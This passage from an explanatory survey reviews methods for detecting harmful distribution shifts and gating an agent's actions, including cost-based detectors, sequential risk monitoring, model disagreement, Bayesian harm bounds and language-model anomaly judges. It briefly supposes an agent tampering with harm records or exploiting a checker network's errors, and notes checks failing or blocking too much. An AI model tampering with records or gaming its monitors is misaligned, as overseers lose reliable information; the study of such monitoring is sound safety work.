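C_new > C̄ + √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of runs, and δ′ is the accepted chance of a false alarm from such bad luck. In one experiment, Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs and obtained a C̄ of 0.1. They accepted a total false alarm rate of 5%, of which 1% covered the chance that C̄ itself was wrong. That leaves 0.04 for δ′, which gives these thresholds:

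| Runs | Average cost must exceed | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.83 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23 |

When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real robot arm.

In a simulation of a drone avoiding obstacles, the method's cost-based detectors almost never flagged a harmless change. One new arrangement of obstacles barely changed the drone's expected cost, and these detectors flagged only 0.1% of the test batches. A detector based on the policy's top probability flagged 100%, and a similar one flagged 98.6%.

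The cost-based detectors could also detect a danger that the policy could not sense. In one test, a fan blew on a real drone whose policy received only depth images, which do not show wind. The detectors' confidence that something was wrong rose with the wind, and at the highest setting they raised an alarm. A score computed from the policy's outputs could not have detected the wind. But the cost-based detectors are slow when the harm is moderate. Ten flights through more tightly packed obstacles were not enough for an alarm at the 95% level.

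The main weakness, which Farid and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot has to fail before the alarm can go off. They suggest using predicted costs instead, but the predictions would have to be accurate in the new conditions.

Showing that new conditions are safe takes even longer. The detector can also report that the expected cost is no higher than in training, but only if the average cost in the new conditions falls far enough below a lower limit on the training cost. In the mug experiment, that limit is at most 0.1, so the robot would need at least 161 runs without a failure to reach the same confidence level.

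Even 161 successes would not show that the next action is safe, because the result is about the average failure rate. Suppose the stacking robot fails with 5% of cubes and with every sphere, and one object in 100 is a sphere. Its overall failure rate is then just under 6%, which an engineer might reasonably accept even though the robot drops every sphere. Engineers can use these tests to decide when to retrain or withdraw a policy, but a gate needs information about the specific action the agent is about to take.

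### Harmful shifts over time

Engineers who check a deployed model every day have a further problem, since each check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often engineers check. They raise an alarm when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + ε

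where ε is the increase that the engineers are willing to tolerate. The lower bound stays valid as data accumulate, even if conditions keep changing. If ε is 5 percentage points, any shift that raises the error rate by less counts as benign.

When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 predictions and then jumps to 20%. The average exceeds 10% only after another 500 predictions, and the test needs still more before it can raise an alarm. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. Mild harm still takes the longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for a related method, that the expected delay is longer when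 the shift increases the model's loss by less.

These tests also require the correct answers, which may arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a lender may learn only months later that a customer has defaulted. In the meantime, companies often monitor changes in the inputs, but these correlate only weakly with losses in performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner while controlling false alarms.

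### Estimating errors without the answers

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to estimate another's errors. The estimates can be rough, because the method only needs to separate large errors from small ones. The method raises an alarm when the share of inputs with a high estimated error increases significantly.

The method detected 83% of harmful shifts in an experiment with artificial changes to data tables, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a more realistic experiment, Amoukou and colleagues used US census data to train models to predict incomes in one state, then tested them on other states and later years. About 2% of the alarms were false, but the method caught only 48% of the harmful shifts.

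The method's guarantee on false alarms assumes that the second model won't start flagging more of the inputs that the first model handles well. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests. A larger cube could cause a more serious violation if the robot's few failures in training happened to involve the largest cubes.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual change by matching each batch of unlabelled data to the previous one, in a chain that starts with the original labelled data. This could work when light fades over several hours, but when a sphere appears between one attempt and the next, there is no gradual change for the method to track.

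Disagreement between models is another substitute for correct answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a method called D3M, which works as follows:

1. They train a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one.
2. On batches of familiar data, they sample many sets of predictions from this range. They record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the classifier's usual answers.
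3. They repeat the calculation on a batch of new data and raise an alarm if the result is unusually high.

The table compares D3M with relative Mahalanobis distance on three shifts that lower accuracy. It shows how often each method detected the shift from batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with a target false alarm rate of 10%:

| New data | Method | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | Relative Mahalanobis | 16% | 40% | 89% |
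| | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| A newer version of CIFAR-10 | Relative Mahalanobis | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart patients at other hospitals | Relative Mahalanobis | 11% | 36% | 66% |
| | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The new photographs in the CIFAR-10 test differ only subtly from the old ones, and the distance score almost never detected them, although the classifier's accuracy had dropped. D3M also raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, where the model's performance had hardly changed. This is good evidence that disagreement can track harm better than distance does. However, D3M's results on heart patients varied widely between training runs, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is noisy on small batches.

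### When plausible theories disagree about an action

Disagreement among the goals or rules that fit the training data can also help in judging a single action. Some goals that fit the coffee robot's training data allow breaking the vase and others don't, so the robot has reason to ask. In the stacking task, the rules "anything can support a cube" and "only flat-topped things can support a cube" fit the training data equally well. Both allow stacking on the larger cube, so the robot can go ahead, but only the first allows stacking on the sphere.

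The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the wider problem concept extrapolation, or extending a goal or concept to situations that the training data do not settle. One approach is to find several interpretations that fit the labelled examples but differ on unlabelled examples from the new setting. The agent can then act cautiously or ask which interpretation is right. This line of work produced the CoinRun agent that learned to collect moved coins without further rewards, but the agent first had to practise on levels with moved coins.

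In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use disagreement between theories to set an upper limit on the probability of harm. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, so the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, which is at least as high as the true probability.

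In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others, so the method ranks them by their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if

P(theory) ≥ α · (P(theory) + total probability of the higher-ranked theories)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The gate blocks an action if any of the remaining theories gives it a probability of harm above a limit, C.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. Only the least likely one predicts trouble with the sphere, and it gives a 90% chance that the stack will collapse. The average prediction is 0.04 × 90%, or 3.6%, so a gate that uses the average with a limit of 5% lets the robot continue. The cautious gate also lets it continue if α is 0.05, because 4% is less than 5% of the total and the gate ignores the third theory. If α is 0.03, the gate keeps that theory, estimates a 90% chance of harm and blocks the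 action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest remaining prediction is never below the true probability of harm. This holds even if the data are dependent or conditions change. The reasoning resembles that of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst plausible model. However, Bengio and colleagues' method checks one proposed action at a time, so engineers could in principle add it to an agent that does not plan this way.

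### How caution affected performance

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game. An agent takes up to 25 steps, choosing one of ten actions with uncertain rewards at each step. It "dies" if a reward exceeds a limit, so high rewards are both attractive and dangerous. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about how an action's features affect its reward.

With α near 1, the gate rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. The agent seldom died with α near 0, but it earned little because the gate rejected almost every action. At intermediate values, the gate performed about as well as one that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For a 95% guarantee here, the theorem requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the agent earns little.

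The limit on harm per action also matters. At a limit of 10%, even a gate given the true theory allowed many deaths. If every action had a 10% chance of killing the agent, it would die within 25 steps about 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theory may always predict harm from a harmless action, however much data the agent has. Computing the probabilities is also hard for realistic sets of theories. If engineers use a neural network to estimate these probabilities, the agent may learn to exploit the network's errors, as the *Road Runner* agent did with its Blocker's errors.

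The correct theory also has to be among the candidates. Armstrong's approach and D3M share this limitation. The opposite problem arises when the owner wants the cubes side by side. All the training data fit the theory "stack the cubes until today, then put them in a row". If that theory keeps enough weight to matter, the agent has a reason to ask today, and a similar theory gives it a reason to ask tomorrow.

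Disagreement between two interpretations of harm can be useful even if the data can never settle it. As long as the records are accurate, actual harm and recorded harm match, so both interpretations fit the data equally well. An agent that considered only recorded harm might tamper with the records. With a small enough α, the gate keeps both interpretations, and it can block tampering before it ever happens if the actual-harm interpretation counts tampering as harmful.

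### Asking a language model whether the anomaly matters

People often dismiss an oddity because they know something about it that has nothing to do with the task. Language models have some of this general knowledge. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use it in a system with a fast detector and a slower judge:

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a text description.
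2. A small language model converts the text into a list of numbers. The system compares the list with those from earlier, successful operation.
3. If the description is unusual, a large language model decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of several fallbacks.
4. While the large model works on its answer, the robot moves in a way that keeps the fallbacks available.

In one demonstration, a drone had to land on a red box. A keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector because it was new, but the language model correctly let the drone land. When another drone was already on the red box, the model sent the landing drone to a blue box.

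Sinha and colleagues also tested the large model's judgement on written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet, such as a plane on a known flight path (harmless) or a fighter jet (dangerous):

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with reasoning | 82% | 28% | 77% |
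| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, with reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

This is the most direct evidence that a system can separate harmful from benign novelty without task-specific examples of either. Current models would probably do better than the older ones tested. But the test used text that already named the important objects, whereas a real system would first have to detect the fighter jet and describe it correctly.

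Text also helped the fast detector ignore irrelevant changes. In a driving simulator, a detector that used image features had a false alarm rate of 5% when its reference data included the test routes, but 57% when the data came only from other routes, because the new scenery looked unusual. Detectors that used text descriptions did not have this problem. A description such as "two cubes on a table" would probably stay the same in brighter light, but a detector that depended on it would also miss light too bright for the robot to see properly.

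The arrangement still depends on the fast detector. If the detector catches 95% of dangerous anomalies and the language model recognizes 89% of those, the system catches about 85%. When the scene looks familiar, the system never calls the language model, so it misses the owner's change of plan unless the description includes the new instruction.

Later results are mixed. Bonagiri and colleagues made the strongest models much safer with a prompt about quitting. Feng and colleagues had a model rate conversations against written principles, but it missed most unfamiliar misbehaviour. It seems easier to recognize that a fighter jet is dangerous than that an assistant's plausible code contains a security hole.

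### Keeping the fallbacks available

A correct judgement must also arrive in time to be useful. In the drone tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer with reasoning, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A drone moving at 2.5 metres per second would fly about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

Sinha and colleagues therefore have the controller plan several routes at once, one to each fallback. The routes share an initial path that lasts at least as long as the language model may take to answer. As a result, the drone usually slows down after an alarm but doesn't have to abandon its task.

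In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the danger was clear succeeded in 15%. The method's proof guarantees that the drone can reach the chosen fallback if the answer arrives in time and the model of the drone's motion is correct, but not that the language model chooses the right fallback.

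### Considering the worst outcome

Sometimes the robot does not need to know whether its action will work. If it tries to put a foam cube on a sphere, at worst the cube will probably fall to the floor, and the robot can pick it up and try something else. A glass cube would break, and the robot could not undo the damage.

Under Chow's rule, an agent should defer when the probability of harm, p, times its size, H, exceeds the loss from deferring, c. If H is no larger than c, the agent can act however likely the harm is, because p cannot exceed 1. For example, if picking up a foam cube takes ten seconds and calling the owner takes a minute, the robot should try.

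When H is larger, the robot can use an upper limit on p instead of p itself, and it should act only if that limit is no higher than c/H. For an action the robot can undo, H is the cost of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime.

This criterion can allow a lot of useful work in unfamiliar situations, since very few of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. It also lets the agent learn from harmless mistakes. For example, when a foam cube falls off a sphere, a robot can learn something about spheres that it could not learn from thousands of successful cube stacks.

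Stakes can also determine which errors other checks should tolerate. Farid and colleagues suggest allowing up to 90% false alarms but only 10% missed harmful shifts when safety is critical, and a more balanced setting otherwise. ThriftyDAgger's risk gate does not account for stakes, so it treats dropping foam the same as dropping glass.

The worst outcome is hard to identify. Almost any action could conceivably end in disaster (the foam cube could roll under someone's foot), so engineers have to exclude outcomes that are too unlikely, which means choosing again which theories to take seriously. The agent may also be wrong about what it can undo, for example if it deletes a file whose backup doesn't work.

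Small losses can add up, too. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 drops 20 foam cubes a day, and someone spends ten seconds picking up each cube, the cleanup takes about 56 hours of work a day, even though no single drop would have justified a call. A limit on the loss from each action therefore needs to come with a limit on the total loss.

### How the checks handle the same four cases

The table applies the checks to the stacking robot. The entries are predictions based on how each check works, not experimental results.

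| Check | Larger cube | Sphere | Much brighter light | Usual cubes, new goal | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model scope | Continues, unless size went with errors in training | Stops only if the features resemble earlier errors | Stops if the light is bright enough to cause errors | Continues wrongly | Which past actions were mistakes |
| Measured performance | Continues | Stops after several failures | Stops if failures increase | Stops after several unwanted stacks, if the cost reflects the new goal | A cost for each completed run |
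| Disagreement between theories | Continues if all plausible theories allow it | Stops if a plausible theory predicts a collapse | Stops if the theories disagree about where the cubes are | Stops only if a plausible theory includes the change | A set of theories that includes the true one |
| Language model | Probably continues | Probably stops | Probably continues, even if the robot can't see well | Continues, because nothing triggers the check | An accurate description and general knowledge |
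| Worst outcome | Continues if mistakes are cheap | Continues if mistakes are cheap | Continues if mistakes are cheap | Continues, and someone rearranges the cubes | What each loss is worth and what the robot can undo |

Every check uses information that was not in the images of cubes. The check must also generalize, because it has to apply that information correctly in the new situation. An error estimator trained on cubes may be wrong about spheres for the same reason the policy is. A language model may have learned that spheres roll but lack the information that this one has a flat base.

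A check can still help, for two reasons. First, judging an action can be easier than choosing one. Amoukou and colleagues argue this for error estimators, which may only have to learn which groups of inputs the main model handles badly. Second, the check can draw on different knowledge and so make different mistakes. Suppose the policy chooses a harmful action in 10% of new situations and the check misses 10% of harmful actions. If the mistakes are independent, the agent takes a harmful action in 1% of new situations. If the check misses every harmful action the policy chooses, the rate stays at 10%.

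The stacking robot could sensibly combine these methods by considering the stakes first. It could try any reversible action that would do little harm if it went wrong, up to a limit on total losses. It could take other actions if all the plausible theories implied they were safe. If the theories conflicted, it could ask a language model, then call the owner if the answer was still unclear. Engineers could track the failure rate to check whether this arrangement was working.

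Most of these checks would still miss the owner's change of plan, because nothing about the cubes or in the robot's training data indicates it. If the cubes are foam, the owner can correct the robot after the first stack. If a wrong stack would do permanent damage, the robot has to confirm the goal before it starts, even though everything looks familiar.
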